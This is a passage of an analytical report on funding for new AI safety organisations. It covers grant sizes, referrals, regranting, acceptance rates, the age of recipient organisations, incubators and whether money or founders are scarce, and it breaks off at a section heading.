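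The size of the grants a funder makes matters as much as whether it accepts open applications. Project Tailwind offers $200,000 to $2 million for the earliest stage, $2 million to $20 million for the next and up to $200 million or more for organisations ready to grow. The three founders who want to test AI models for deceptive behaviour could apply there for their first year's budget, but not for the $50,000 they need to produce a first result. They could apply for that to BlueDot, which makes seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000. Its form takes 45 minutes to fill in, and it decides in about four weeks. GTR asks for one to three pages and a CV and tries to respond within 21 days. The Transformative AI Fund says it responds in six to eight weeks, but warns on its form that it may take longer.

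Other funders offer few openings to founders they don't know. Macroscopic publishes an email address but does not answer most proposals. Schmidt Sciences takes no unsolicited proposals, and its three AI safety calls of 2026 had all closed by August. It had planned to decide on two of them by the end of the summer, but by 1 November it had announced no winners. A founder waiting on one of those decisions would still not have known whether to hire.

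### What an introduction does

An introduction gets a proposal to a grantmaker who might otherwise never open it. The referrer can also share information that an application form cannot capture, such as how a founder behaved when an earlier project went wrong. Referrers put their reputations at stake, because a grantmaker will take their next recommendation less seriously if they vouch for a poor project. The grantmaker can therefore also learn something from whom a careful referrer does not recommend.

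The Long-Term Future Fund's published explanations show how much such information can influence its decisions. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, describes 34 grants from the second half of that year. The managers approved one grant of $44,552 largely on the recommendation of another fund, which had referred the recipients. They gave $45,000 to someone who wanted to apprentice with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The manager responsible knew little about the apprentice but admired Wentworth. A new interdisciplinary fellowship received $305,000, mainly because its organisers had lined up strong mentors.

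Not every grant depended on connections. The fund paid $14,125 to an applicant identified in the report only by an online pseudonym, for a new way of seeing what the parts of a neural network do. The manager thought the idea was speculative but interesting enough to try. The grant was much smaller than the others, however, and the fund planned to renew it only if the results were promising.

Simple arithmetic shows why information about a person matters even to a grantmaker with no favourites. Suppose the true quality of applicants averages 5 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2, and the funding bar is 7. Two applicants both look like a 9. The grantmaker has worked with one of them, so the typical error in that impression is 1 point. The other is a stranger, and the typical error is 3. If quality and errors both follow a bell curve, the best estimate for each applicant is:

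5 + (9 − 5) × 2² ÷ (2² + error²)

This gives 8.2 for the acquaintance and 6.2 for the stranger, who falls below the bar despite making the same impression. Now suppose a former manager of the stranger confirms that impression in enough detail to cut the typical error to 1.5 points. The estimate rises to 7.6 and the stranger gets the grant, because the introduction has made the grantmaker more confident in the same good impression.

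A grantmaker's essay, *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, gives the same reasoning in words. Projects that a funder picks because they look excellent tend to be worse than they look, especially when the funder's evaluations are noisy. The essay therefore advises discounting attractive but uncertain projects somewhat. This discount applies mostly to new organisations, which are uncertain almost by definition.

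### "Why has nobody else funded you?"

Some people in the field say that every funder asks new projects without contacts why nobody else has funded them already. They say each funder waits for another to go first, so the project never starts. This account is second-hand and isn't based on any count of how often this happens, but the likely reasoning behind the funders' question is partly sound.

A funder's money makes a difference only where others will not pay. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* points out that others may have seen a flaw in those projects. Suppose half of all new projects deserve money, and a funder who looks closely backs 60 percent of the deserving ones and 20 percent of the rest. One refusal then lowers the chance that a project deserves money from 50 to 33 percent, and a second, independent refusal lowers it to 20 percent.

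But if the second funder never read the proposal, or followed the first funder's decision, the second refusal adds no information and the chance is still 33 percent. As earlier sections described, funders often refuse because they lack time, because a project is too small or because of their donors' preferences. A grantmaker who treats such refusals as judgments of quality will underrate the project.

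The essay's remedy is to ask the other grantmakers what they know. This works well when they can answer freely, but sometimes part of their reasoning is secret or would take too long to explain. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) mentions projects that looked good at first but that the Long-Term Future Fund declined, often because of something surprising it had learned in private. Relying on private information can protect donors from a dishonest or reckless applicant, but it can also harm an honest one, who may never learn what someone said and so can't correct it.

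### The case for searching, and whom it leaves out

Searching for projects lets a grantmaker start from what the field lacks instead of from the applications it receives, and leaves it with fewer applications to read. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers turned down 153 of 825 applications without full consideration in the eleven months to March 2024. In a newer round on the website grantmaking.ai, 143 of 581 were screened out. Coefficient Giving now uses software to remove Project Tailwind submissions that are off-topic or seem AI-generated.

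A funder who finds a project first also has less reason to worry that others have rejected it. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind with a regranting budget, gave $60,000 to a fellowship for AI bloggers that he thought existing funders had missed. As far as he could tell, its lack of money did not mean that others had looked at it and found a problem.

A grantmaker's search for projects starts with people they already know, who are likely to have lived in the same cities, attended the same programmes and gone to the same parties. Someone who advises a ministry in Nairobi on AI rules may never meet a grantmaker from San Francisco or London. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announced the website in 2026, most opportunities are hidden in "insider networks", scattered across private emails and chat channels. The website's team was promoting its own product, and the claim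 is hard to check from outside, but funders' own descriptions of how they find grants are consistent with it.

The best evidence that searches miss people is the response a funder gets when it advertises widely. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched its Alignment Project in July 2025. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Few grantmakers could have named that many institutions interested in the subject.

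However, a wide range of applicants does not guarantee a wide range of winners. AISI illustrated its results with three projects: one from a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most famous AI researchers; one led by economists at Yale and MIT; and one by two physicists at Stanford. The economists' project shows that an open call can attract people from outside AI safety, but they had distinguished careers to support their application, which a 24-year-old founder does not. AISI chose these three projects to advertise the programme, so the people behind the other 57 may be less eminent.

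### How far regrantors reach

Regranting is meant to provide the benefits of personal knowledge without depending on one small group of grantmakers. When Manifund introduced its first ten regrantors for 2025, each had at least $100,000 to give away and could approve a grant alone. The money can reach the recipient in less than a week. The ten worked for AI companies, research nonprofits and other organisations, including DeepMind, METR and Apollo Research. One already made grants at Longview.

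The programme deliberately relies on regrantors' networks. Manifund encourages "local" grants, to people the regrantor knows and the large funders do not. It is less keen on grants to organisations that have raised more than $1 million, since other funders should be able to find those. When choosing regrantors, it looks for people with good judgement, about five free hours a month and no easy access to other money. It also wants them to come from different cities, subjects and employers, because regrantors who know the same people would find the same projects.

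The grants are public, and Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 of them, totalling about $2 million, between April 2025 and June 2026. About three-quarters were for roughly $10,000 or less, far below what Coefficient Giving or Longview would consider. They paid for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference, a national group in Germany, a start-up exchange programme on Chinese AI governance and single posters at academic conferences. Joel Becker of METR gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney, and no other regrantor contributed. A conventional funder would probably have missed all of these projects or found the grants too small to process.

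Regrantors gave the larger sums in more familiar ways. Forethought, which studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors, or 18 percent of the total. Nanda, who gave $200,000 of that, had asked Forethought to apply. Four regrantors gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, a long-established group that runs LessWrong and has raised far more than $1 million. One of them argued that Lightcone has a harder time than most with the usual funders, which is consistent with Oliver Habryka's dispute with Good Ventures. In Lightcone's case, regrantors filled a gap that came from a donor's preferences rather than from the group being new.

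The regrantors' comments show that they relied on other people's opinions when assessing people they knew less well. Becker wrote that his view of Lyptus, which is across the Pacific from most of the field's money, was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project gave $40,000 to a small team with an unusual research topic after asking several people he trusted about it.

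Some regrantors started as Manifund grantees. Manifund compares this to successful company founders becoming investors, and it shifts decisions towards people who have recently needed money. It may also mean that the same people gradually come to fund one another. Readers cannot tell from the public list whether this is happening, because it omits the projects that regrantors turned down and those they never heard about.

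For a newcomer, the most useful part of a regrant may be the regrantor's explanation for it. Manifund believes that early public comments by two regrantors probably helped Timaeus, a research organisation, raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A grant of a few thousand dollars can introduce a newcomer to later funders if it comes with a named expert's reasons for them to read.

### One application for many funders

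Founders who approach five funders usually fill in five forms with slightly different versions of the same questions. Grantmaking.ai was meant to replace these forms with one public profile for each organisation or researcher, showing their remaining runway and where else they had applied. Experienced reviewers would add recommendations. A new donor with $500,000 could then look for projects that several trusted people liked and that still needed money.

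The team tested the idea with a $1 million round in summer 2026. According to Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, applicants could ask for $5,000 to $50,000 to reduce existential risk from AI, and they did not need a registered organisation. Most of each application would be public. The round opened on 29 June, and the organisers gave priority to applications sent by 13 July and aimed to finish by 28 July. They also set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, so that an outsider with good judgement could earn some influence.

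Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch reviewed the applications. All three were also Manifund regrantors, so although the new platform let strangers apply, it relied on established judges. The number of applications must have limited how closely they could read each one. If they divided the 581 applications equally and read until the planned finish, each had to assess about nine every working day, on top of their normal jobs.

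The round funded 33 projects, or 5.7 percent of applications, with an average grant of $30,303. Reviewers had endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 of those got nothing from the round, which suggests that there were more good projects than the budget could fund. During the round, however, someone answering applicants' questions in the discussion wrote that there seemed to be more money than great applicants. Both could be true if reviewers endorsed many projects that they considered good but not outstanding.

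The organisers had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective on 14 August, they wrote that they had many ideas but needed time to settle their plans, and by 1 November they had not announced a second round. Unsuccessful applicants got another chance because Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, as well as from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. A single application can already reach several sets of donors.

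Sharing applications has drawbacks. When applying takes less effort, more people apply to every round and each funder has more to read. Public comments can also make funders' judgements less independent. One reader warned that reviewers might be swayed by the first few comments or by names they recognised, and proposed that reviewers record their views privately before reading the discussion. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. If one early critic puts off three later donors, the applicant gets three more refusals that add no new information. The organisers listed popularity contests and harm from public criticism among the risks.

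### Acceptance rates

Several funders publish enough data to calculate a success rate for open applications. For comparison, the next table also includes one round from outside the field. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports the results of that round, which the blogger Scott Alexander ran and which was open to every cause. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a programme of Lightcone Infrastructure, supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed, so its figures cover only past applications.

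| Round | Applications | Awards | Rate | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 5.7% | $30,303 |
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | under 7.5% | at most £450,000 |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | over 100 | 8 | under 8% | $16,500 |
| ACX Grants, 2025 (all causes) | 654 | 42 | 6.4% | – |
| BlueDot rapid grants, to 1 November 2026 | – | 1,181 | – | about $3,000 |
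| BlueDot career grants, to 1 November 2026 | – | 95 | – | about $59,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | $34,600 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19.3% | about $39,600 |

Recent open rounds funded similar shares of applications, roughly one in thirteen to one in eighteen. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the rounds offered very different amounts to different people and the organisers counted applications in different ways.

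The Alignment Project, a government scheme with private backers, is the least like the others. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of its £27 million. If the first 60 projects received all of the money, the average award was £450,000; it was lower if AISI kept some for the next round. The first stage rejected a far larger share of applicants than the later review. AISI's staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the ability of the team, and shortlisted only 101. They then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before experts and a moderation board reviewed the full proposals. Of the shortlisted projects, 59 percent received funding.

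BlueDot may be the easiest of these funders for a beginner to get money from, but the published figures cannot confirm this because they leave out the number of applications. In the 17 days before 1 November, BlueDot added 104 rapid grants, about six a day, for work such as small projects, events and travel. The form takes about 15 minutes and a decision takes five days on average, so applying makes sense even if the odds are poor.

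A funder's acceptance rate depends on who applies as well as on its standards, so a low rate does not prove that the standards are high. By one rough estimate, the FTX Future Fund accepted about 4 percent of applications in 2022, although its bar was probably lower than the Long-Term Future Fund's a year later. It had advertised huge sums worldwide and attracted many weak applications. A specialised fund that few unsuitable people have heard of can accept a third of its applicants and still have high standards.

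The grantmaking.ai round paid out about $1,700 for each application it received, and the Long-Term Future Fund recommended about $7,600 for each in the last period the table covers. For the Alignment Project, the figure could be as high as £34,000. These are averages across all applicants, strong and weak, but eligible founders may find them more useful than the acceptance rate when deciding which application to spend a week writing.

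### One fund's rates, counted in different ways

Acceptance rates depend on which applications are counted. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19.3 percent of all applications in the eleven months to March 2024, or 23.7 percent excluding quick rejections of plainly unsuitable ones. Excluding the applications that grantmaking.ai screened would raise the rate for its round from 5.7 to 7.5 percent. Applicants to that round could submit several proposals from one account, so the share of people who won funding may differ from the share of applications that did.

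The fund's earlier figures contain a larger discrepancy. The Long-Term Future Fund reported 878 applications and 263 grants between March 2022 and March 2023, a rate of 30 percent. But *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a rate of 37.4 percent for January 2022 to April 2023, with 327 grants paid. That implies about 870 applications in sixteen months, slightly fewer than the fund reported for just thirteen of those months. The higher rate therefore seems to leave out some applications, perhaps those that applicants had withdrawn or that managers had not yet decided.

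The only acceptance rates available for all three of the fund's reports exclude quick rejections. By that measure, the fund accepted 54 percent of applications in the second half of 2021, 50 percent from January 2022 to April 2023 and 23.7 percent in the following eleven months. A shortage of money explains the last fall better than a rise in irrelevant applications does, because the fund had raised its bar and the quick rejections should have removed most of the irrelevant applications.

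Before November 2022, an application needed an average score of 2.0 on the managers' scale of −5 to +5. The threshold then rose to 2.5, where it stayed until July 2023, and to 2.9 later that year. It peaked around September 2023. By the time Zhang and colleagues wrote their report in 2024, new donations had allowed the fund to lower the threshold to roughly its early 2023 level.

The fund illustrated these numbers for donors with fictional applications based on real ones. With $1 million to spend in six months, it could pay a physics PhD student $7,500 to spend four months moving into AI safety. It would need $5 million, which corresponded to a bar of 2.5, to also fund a recent master's graduate, who would receive $75,000 to work with a senior researcher for nine months. With $7.5 million, or a bar of 2.0, it could also give $85,000 to a computer scientist whose earlier grant had produced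 little and who wanted to try a different field.

Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, described a common type of borderline applicant. A recent graduate of a leading university wants to spend six to twelve months on a project that a well-known mentor finds exciting but the managers do not. The applicant shows some commitment and above-average but not exceptional ability. Zhang thought a typical application of this kind was just above the bar before November 2022 and slightly below it afterwards. The same person with the same proposal could have won a grant in October but been refused in December, and might easily have concluded from the refusal that the idea was bad.

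The managers sometimes disagreed about who was above the bar. A group that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety asked for $99,330. The manager in charge strongly favoured the grant, but two colleagues thought the group was taking on too much and doubted the quality of its work. The grant passed a vote. Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund, like the S-process, tended to favour a project if one person was very excited about it and the others were neutral. An applicant's odds therefore depended partly on which manager handled the application.

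### Applying more than once

Combining these rates as if rounds were independent probably overstates the share of a typical group of applicants who will win at least one grant, because the same strong projects tend to win repeatedly. For an applicant with a 6 percent chance in each of five rounds, this calculation gives a 27 percent chance of at least one grant.

Suppose a tenth of applicants have a 51 percent chance in every round and the others have a 1 percent chance. The average is still 6 percent. After five rounds, 97 percent of the strong applicants have won at least once, compared with 5 percent of the others, or 14 percent overall. Strong applicants should therefore keep trying after one or two refusals, but a new founder rarely knows which group they belong to. Several rounds share judges, so a second application is worth most when someone new will read it.

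## Whether founder background and organisation age predict fundraising success

Nobody appears to have published a survey or dataset that relates the money AI safety organisations raise to their founders' previous employers, degrees, training programmes, location or ties to funders. Nobody appears to have measured fundraising success by organisation age either, at least not with unsuccessful applicants included. There is therefore no reliable estimate of how much a job at Google DeepMind or a place at MATS improves a founder's chances, or how much being new reduces them.

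Individual cases cannot show whether founder background predicts fundraising success. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group founded by a former congressman, had 34 employees in spring 2026 and probably an annual budget above $20 million, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026). The founder's political career may well have helped. To find out how much, a researcher would have to compare former politicians who tried to start AI policy groups, including those who failed, with similar founders from other careers.

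### What the existing data leave out

That estimate comes from a contractor whom MATS paid to map the field over several weeks in spring 2026. The contractor looked for every organisation working on AI safety and recorded or estimated each one's headcount and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. MATS owns the data, and the contractor expected MATS to publish a formal report later in the year. Headcount and spending show how large an organisation is, but not who founded it or which funders turned it down.

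Two other datasets have different gaps. One covers the training of 647 alumni of nine AI safety fellowships, 139 of whom took part in at least one other fellowship, but not whether they later raised money. Manifund's Trace database covers more than 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients, but not the founders' careers. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the database's cause labels and that some funders' totals are guesses. A researcher could combine the two datasets by looking up each recipient's founders, but this would still leave out unsuccessful applicants, whose names funders rarely publish.

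Ties to funders are especially hard to study after grants have been made. The contractor noticed that the same person held senior positions at four organisations, and learned that he had long been a central funder of the field. He and other frequent funders had often taken leadership or advisory roles at groups they supported. A survey of funded organisations would therefore find many close ties to funders, even if most of those ties began with the grant. To test whether connections help, a researcher would need to know which funders the founders knew before they first applied.

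It is also unclear what counts as a new organisation. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* describes many apparently abandoned websites that contain only a statement of the problem and a contact address. Counting each one as a failed organisation would make new organisations look very unsuccessful, but excluding them all would omit founders who stopped because they could not raise money.

### The age of recipients in one round

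Grant records can at least show how old successful applicants were. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives founding years for 108 organisations, excluding duplicates. Its author found the organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then used their websites to estimate staff numbers.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 88 grants in 2025, and 27 of them went to organisations on this list. One of the 27 is OAISIS, a whistleblower support group listed under its later name, the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Organisations founded in 2023 or later count as new here because they were less than three years old at the time.

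| Year founded | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2017 | 4 | $2.28 million | $571,000 |
| 2018–2020 | 6 | $2.13 million | $356,000 |
| 2021–2022 | 5 | $2.91 million | $582,000 |
| 2023 | 6 | $3.63 million | $604,000 |
| 2024 | 6 | $4.20 million | $700,000 |

New organisations received 12 of the 27 grants (44 percent) and $7.83 million of the $15.15 million (52 percent). Their average grant was $652,000, compared with $489,000 for older organisations, but the medians were almost the same, at about $350,000 for new organisations and $336,000 for older ones. Three large grants account for the higher average: $2.04 million to the AI Futures Project, $1.64 million to the AI Policy Institute and $1.13 million to Palisade Research. Together they made up 61 percent of the money that went to new organisations.

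Newer recipients differed more clearly from older ones in how they received their money. Seven of the 12 grants to new organisations went through another charity, compared with two of the 15 grants to older ones. The AI Policy Institute received its $1.64 million through the Hack Foundation. A new organisation could evidently win a large grant without charitable status, although it still needed a fiscal sponsor.

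New organisations also had less of their funding in matching pledges, 34 percent compared with 52 percent for older ones. Applicants chose whether to accept a matching pledge and at what rate. FAR.AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, both founded before 2023, chose to receive 25 cents for each dollar they raised elsewhere. FAR.AI therefore had to raise about $2.9 million to collect its full $719,000. All the new organisations with pledges chose rates between 75 cents and $1.50. Older organisations may have been more confident of finding other donors, but these few choices are weak evidence of that.

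The sample is also unlikely to represent the whole round. The 61 grants outside it averaged about $314,000, compared with $561,000 for the 27 inside it, so the author's search probably favoured larger and more visible organisations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the fund's AI grants at about $29 million, roughly twice the amount in the sample. New organisations' share of that total could therefore range from 27 percent, if they received none of the remaining AI money, to 75 percent, if they received all of it.

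The sample is so small that a few debatable founding dates also affect the results. MIRI is listed both as a research organisation founded in 2000 and as an advocacy organisation founded in 2024, after it changed direction. The table uses 2000. Using 2024 would raise the new organisations' share of the money from 52 to 62 percent. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, has a founding year of 2023 but began a year earlier as a team inside the Alignment Research Center. Treating METR as older would lower the share to 48 percent.

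Some grants outside the sample raise the same problem. The fund recommended $170,000 for a laboratory at Cornell University and about $1 million for a technology and security centre at RAND. Both institutions are old, but a team inside one may be new. Such a team can use its host's reputation, accountants and legal status, so it does not face the same difficulties as founders without a charity.

### Why these figures are not success rates

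New organisations received 44 percent of the grants, but this does not show how likely they were to get one, because the fund's list leaves out rejected applicants. If the 12 grants to new organisations had come from 24 applications and the 15 grants to older ones from 30, both groups would have had a success rate of 50 percent. If new organisations had submitted 120 applications, their success rate would have been 10 percent, but they would still have received 44 percent of the grants.

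A rough check against the founding list suggests, at first sight, that age made no difference. New organisations make up 48 of the list's 108 entries, also 44 percent. Twelve of those 48 (25 percent) received a grant in the fund's 2025 round, compared with 14 of the 60 older organisations (23 percent). One older organisation, Rethink Priorities, received two grants.

But many organisations on the list probably never applied, since it includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the European AI Office and several university laboratories. Some older nonprofits may have had no need to apply because Coefficient Giving gave them enough money, while newer ones may have tried every funder they could find. So despite the similar percentages, new applicants may have done better than older ones, equally well or much worse.

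The sample is even less informative about an organisation's first year. None of the 27 recipients was founded in 2025, and an organisation founded late that year would have been too late to apply. METR counts as new under a three-year limit, but by September 2025 it had an estimated 31 full-time staff, whereas our three hypothetical founders have yet to run their first test.

Researchers could measure the effect of an organisation's age if a funder released anonymous records of every application, with the founding date, the amount requested, the decision and the reviewers' scores. They could then compare new and old applicants with similar plans and budgets. If the records also included founders' previous jobs and training, they could help show whether the funder was reacting to an organisation's newness itself or to the shorter track record that usually comes with it.

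### How many organisations people have started

Many people started AI safety organisations despite any difficulty in raising money. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 16 organisations founded in 2022, 16 in 2023, 25 in 2024 and seven in 2025. A separate chronology of 323 events in the field up to June 2026 records 24 foundings in 2024, the most in any year, and seven in 2025. The two counts are probably not independent, because they include many of the same organisations.

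The apparent drop in 2025 may not be real. The growth analysis dates from September 2025, and its author pointed out that it was missing organisations from later in the year. The chronology covers all of 2025, but young organisations often remain little known for a year or two. Some of the growth up to 2024 also reflects better records, because the chronology's compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones.

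Of the 15 technical groups listed as founded in 2024, 12 had an estimated five or fewer full-time staff in 2025. Several of the 15 are companies with investors, and one, ARIA, is a British government agency, so they are weak evidence of how easily nonprofits raised donations. A commenter who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that the list gave his centre 10 technical staff when the true number was about 18, and that it omitted many Chinese groups.

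These counts cannot show whether a shortage of money prevented more people from starting organisations. A founder who failed to raise $50,000 and returned to an ordinary job may never have given the organisation a name, a website or a founding date. Lists of new organisations leave out these people, much as grant lists leave out rejected applicants.

### Incubators and seed programmes

Incubators, which help people found organisations, see founders earlier than most funders do. The next table compares five programmes. The details are as of 1 November 2026, except for Catalyze Impact's.

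| Programme | Who can take part | Money | Other help | Later fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact, winter 2024/25 | Nonprofit and for-profit founders worldwide | Access to a network of seed funders | Mentors, advisers and offices in London | Several of 11 organisations had some initial funding |
| Halcyon Futures | Founders in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, who enquire by email | Nonprofit grants up to $3 million; investments up to $5 million, sometimes more | Help with launching an organisation | $500 million across 30 launches, by its own count |
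| BlueDot Seed Grants | Anyone with a new AI safety or biosecurity project | $20,000 to $200,000 over 6 to 12 months | Introductions to larger funders | No figures |
| BlueDot Incubator Week | Applicants chosen for a five-day programme in San Francisco | Up to $200,000 if BlueDot backs the pitch | Travel and other expenses | Over $10 million, from 50 participants |
| Project Tailwind | Founders of ambitious AI safety organisations | $200,000 to over $200 million | A list of organisations Coefficient Giving wants to exist | Too recent to measure |

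Catalyze Impact's pilot programme offers the clearest evidence of what funding new founders wanted. Most of its 11 organisations asked for between $100,000 and $700,000. Wiser Human, which tests whether AI models can get around safeguards, wanted $400,000 to hire researchers. Lyra Research wanted $100,000 for six months, mostly for AI agents to do safety research. TamperSec, which makes hardware to protect AI chips from tampering, could use $2 million in total. Live Theory wanted $100,000 to $500,000 to pay about four people who were already spending much of their time on the project.

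Only Live Theory appears by name among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations. It was due to receive $128,000, but $70,000 of that was a matching pledge, so only $58,000 did not depend on finding other donors. The other ten did not necessarily fail. Some were companies, some may not have applied to the fund, and one was operating under a confidential name. At least two had supporters. Luthien, which develops safeguards against untrustworthy AI models, had a seed grant from AISTOF, and TamperSec had already received support from four organisations, including the fund and Catalyze.

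Catalyze depends on some of the same donors as the founders it trains. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a $74,000 grant to Catalyze, less than most of its participants were seeking. An incubator in this position can offer introductions and advice, but it cannot guarantee that its graduates will be able to pay their staff.

Halcyon Futures reports much larger sums. Manifund quotes Halcyon's totals as 30 new organisations and companies, $500 million in follow-on funding and 200 career transitions. The follow-on funding averages about $17 million per launch, but a typical organisation may have raised far less. If one company had raised $250 million, the other 29 would average under $9 million. Halcyon offers grants of up to $500,000 and also invests in companies, so a large part of the $500 million may have come from investors expecting a return. A nonprofit founder cannot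 assume that donors would provide similar amounts.

BlueDot's figure for Incubator Week implies an average of more than $200,000 per participant. Some teams may include several participants, so the average per organisation could be higher. BlueDot funds participants within two weeks of good progress, so those it funds have been selected a second time after admission. They would probably have raised more than the others even if BlueDot's funding had no effect.

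BlueDot also listed ten projects on its Missions page that it wanted someone to take on with a Seed Grant. All ten were in biosecurity, with AI safety projects to follow. In October 2026, BlueDot and the start-up investor Entrepreneurs First announced Fulcrum, an AI safety programme that begins with a seven-day remote challenge. People who finish it can be considered for BlueDot grants and for Entrepreneurs First's fellowships and investments. The organisers had not announced how much money would be available.

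Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind gives the most direct evidence that a large funder values a particular background. Coefficient Giving wrote at the programme's launch in September 2026 that many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. This shows where Coefficient Giving hopes to find founders, but not whether applicants from AI companies are more likely to get money. Data on Tailwind's applicants and decisions could eventually test that.

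### Did the programme help, or did it choose well?

Even an accurate fundraising total does not measure how much an incubator helped, because incubators try to choose people who would succeed anyway, some of whom would have raised money without the programme.

Suppose 200 founders apply to an incubator. Forty are strong candidates, each with a 60 percent chance of raising a seed grant unaided, and the other 160 each have a 10 percent chance. The incubator judges people well and admits 15 strong founders and five others. Without help, nine or ten of these 20 would be expected to raise a seed grant. With the incubator's help, 11 do.

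The programme has therefore helped one or two founders, raising its success rate by 7.5 percentage points to 55 percent. The expected rate among the 180 rejected applicants is 17 percent, but most of this 38-point gap comes from the incubator's choice of founders, so comparing the two groups would overstate the programme's effect.

A fairer comparison would follow applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar, so a large difference in later fundraising would suggest that the programme itself helped. An incubator with more good applicants than places could also choose among the borderline ones by lottery. Researchers have run experiments on founders in other funding markets, but none of the five programmes in the table has published such a comparison.

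An incubator can also help in ways that fundraising totals don't measure. It might persuade a founder to abandon a poor idea before spending a year on it, which would reduce the amount raised but save time and money. It might also make a funder's search easier by introducing a founder the funder would not otherwise have known about. That founder benefits, but if the funder has a fixed budget, another project may lose the same amount.

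Regrantors' success stories have a similar problem. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) highlights the $143,000 that four regrantors gave Timaeus in August 2023 as its initial funding. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, which won Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. The early money probably mattered a lot to Timaeus, but the $160 million is not a return on it, because Resolution had a prominent leader and a much larger plan. Manifund chose the example to help raise money for its next programme, arguing that a few big successes can justify many small grants.

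Resolution was new when it received the grant, but part of its team had already worked together as Timaeus for about three years and attracted several funders. Counting Resolution simply as a new organisation would exaggerate how willing Coefficient Giving is to give large sums to untested groups.

### Is money scarce, or are founders?

People in the field disagree about why there are not more promising new organisations. Some think good founders cannot get enough money. Others think money is available but too few people are able and willing to use it well.

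One evaluator's experience offers some evidence of a shortage of money. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applications when he first evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. He found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many of the organisations were growing beyond what the evaluators could support. Because the same person judged all three rounds, differences between evaluators cannot explain the change, although his own standards may have shifted. His account covers growing organisations of every age, so it does not show that new ones were the worst off.

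In September 2026, Coefficient Giving took nearly the opposite view, writing that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. It had a reason to stress the shortage because it was trying to recruit founders and employees, but it was also backing the claim with money. The dates matter too, because Mowshowitz wrote before the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round grew to $63.13 million and before Coefficient Giving's AI funding roughly tripled.

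The average grant from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026, based on the 75 grants Manifund had counted for 2026 by mid-October. Adding the unlisted grants for Resolution, Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman's institute would raise the 2026 average to about $6.2 million, but many smaller grants may also be missing, and including those would lower it.

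Funders would be expected to make larger grants if they had plenty of money but trusted few organisations with it. The number of technical AI safety organisations had been growing by about 24 percent a year, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, while Coefficient Giving's funding more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. But grantmakers who are short of time also make larger grants, even when many smaller projects deserve support. *We're building grantmaking.ai* offers this third explanation, arguing that the field is about to receive billions of dollars but has too few grantmakers to distribute it, especially to smaller projects.

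The supply of founders also depends on money, so a shortage at one salary may disappear at a higher one. A researcher at an AI company may be unwilling to give up a high salary for a one-year grant, but might apply if the funder offered three years of pay. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its existing grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for staff.

A grantmaker may also fail to recognise a strong founder who has no published work or contacts. If it rejects that founder, the two will disagree about whether the field is short of strong founders or money. A small grant for a first piece of work could show whether the grantmaker misjudged the applicant, provided someone records the result.

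Researchers could do this on a larger scale with the grantmaking.ai round, which left at least 58 endorsed applications without money. They could survey those applicants a year later to learn whether they had found other funding, how long it took and what they had produced. If most had found money quickly, it would be hard to argue that good small projects were generally short of funds. If many had stopped, and independent reviewers still thought their plans were good, the case that such projects are underfunded would be much stronger.

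## What other funding markets suggest about why newness is a handicap

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that young organisations fail more often than old ones, and called this the *liability of newness*. Among other reasons, their staff are still learning unfamiliar jobs, and the organisations have to rely on strangers who have little reason to trust them. Difficulty in raising money is only part of this liability, and AI safety funders have published too little data to explain that difficulty. But researchers have studied start-up investors and public science funders, who also have to judge unproven people and ideas.

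Studies of other funding markets bear on four possible explanations for why new organisations struggle to raise money, none of which requires grantmakers to dislike them. Funders may have weak evidence about newcomers, early grants may lead to later ones, newcomers may lack contacts, and small grants may not justify the work of investigating them, especially if each funder is waiting for another to go first.

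### Weak evidence about quality

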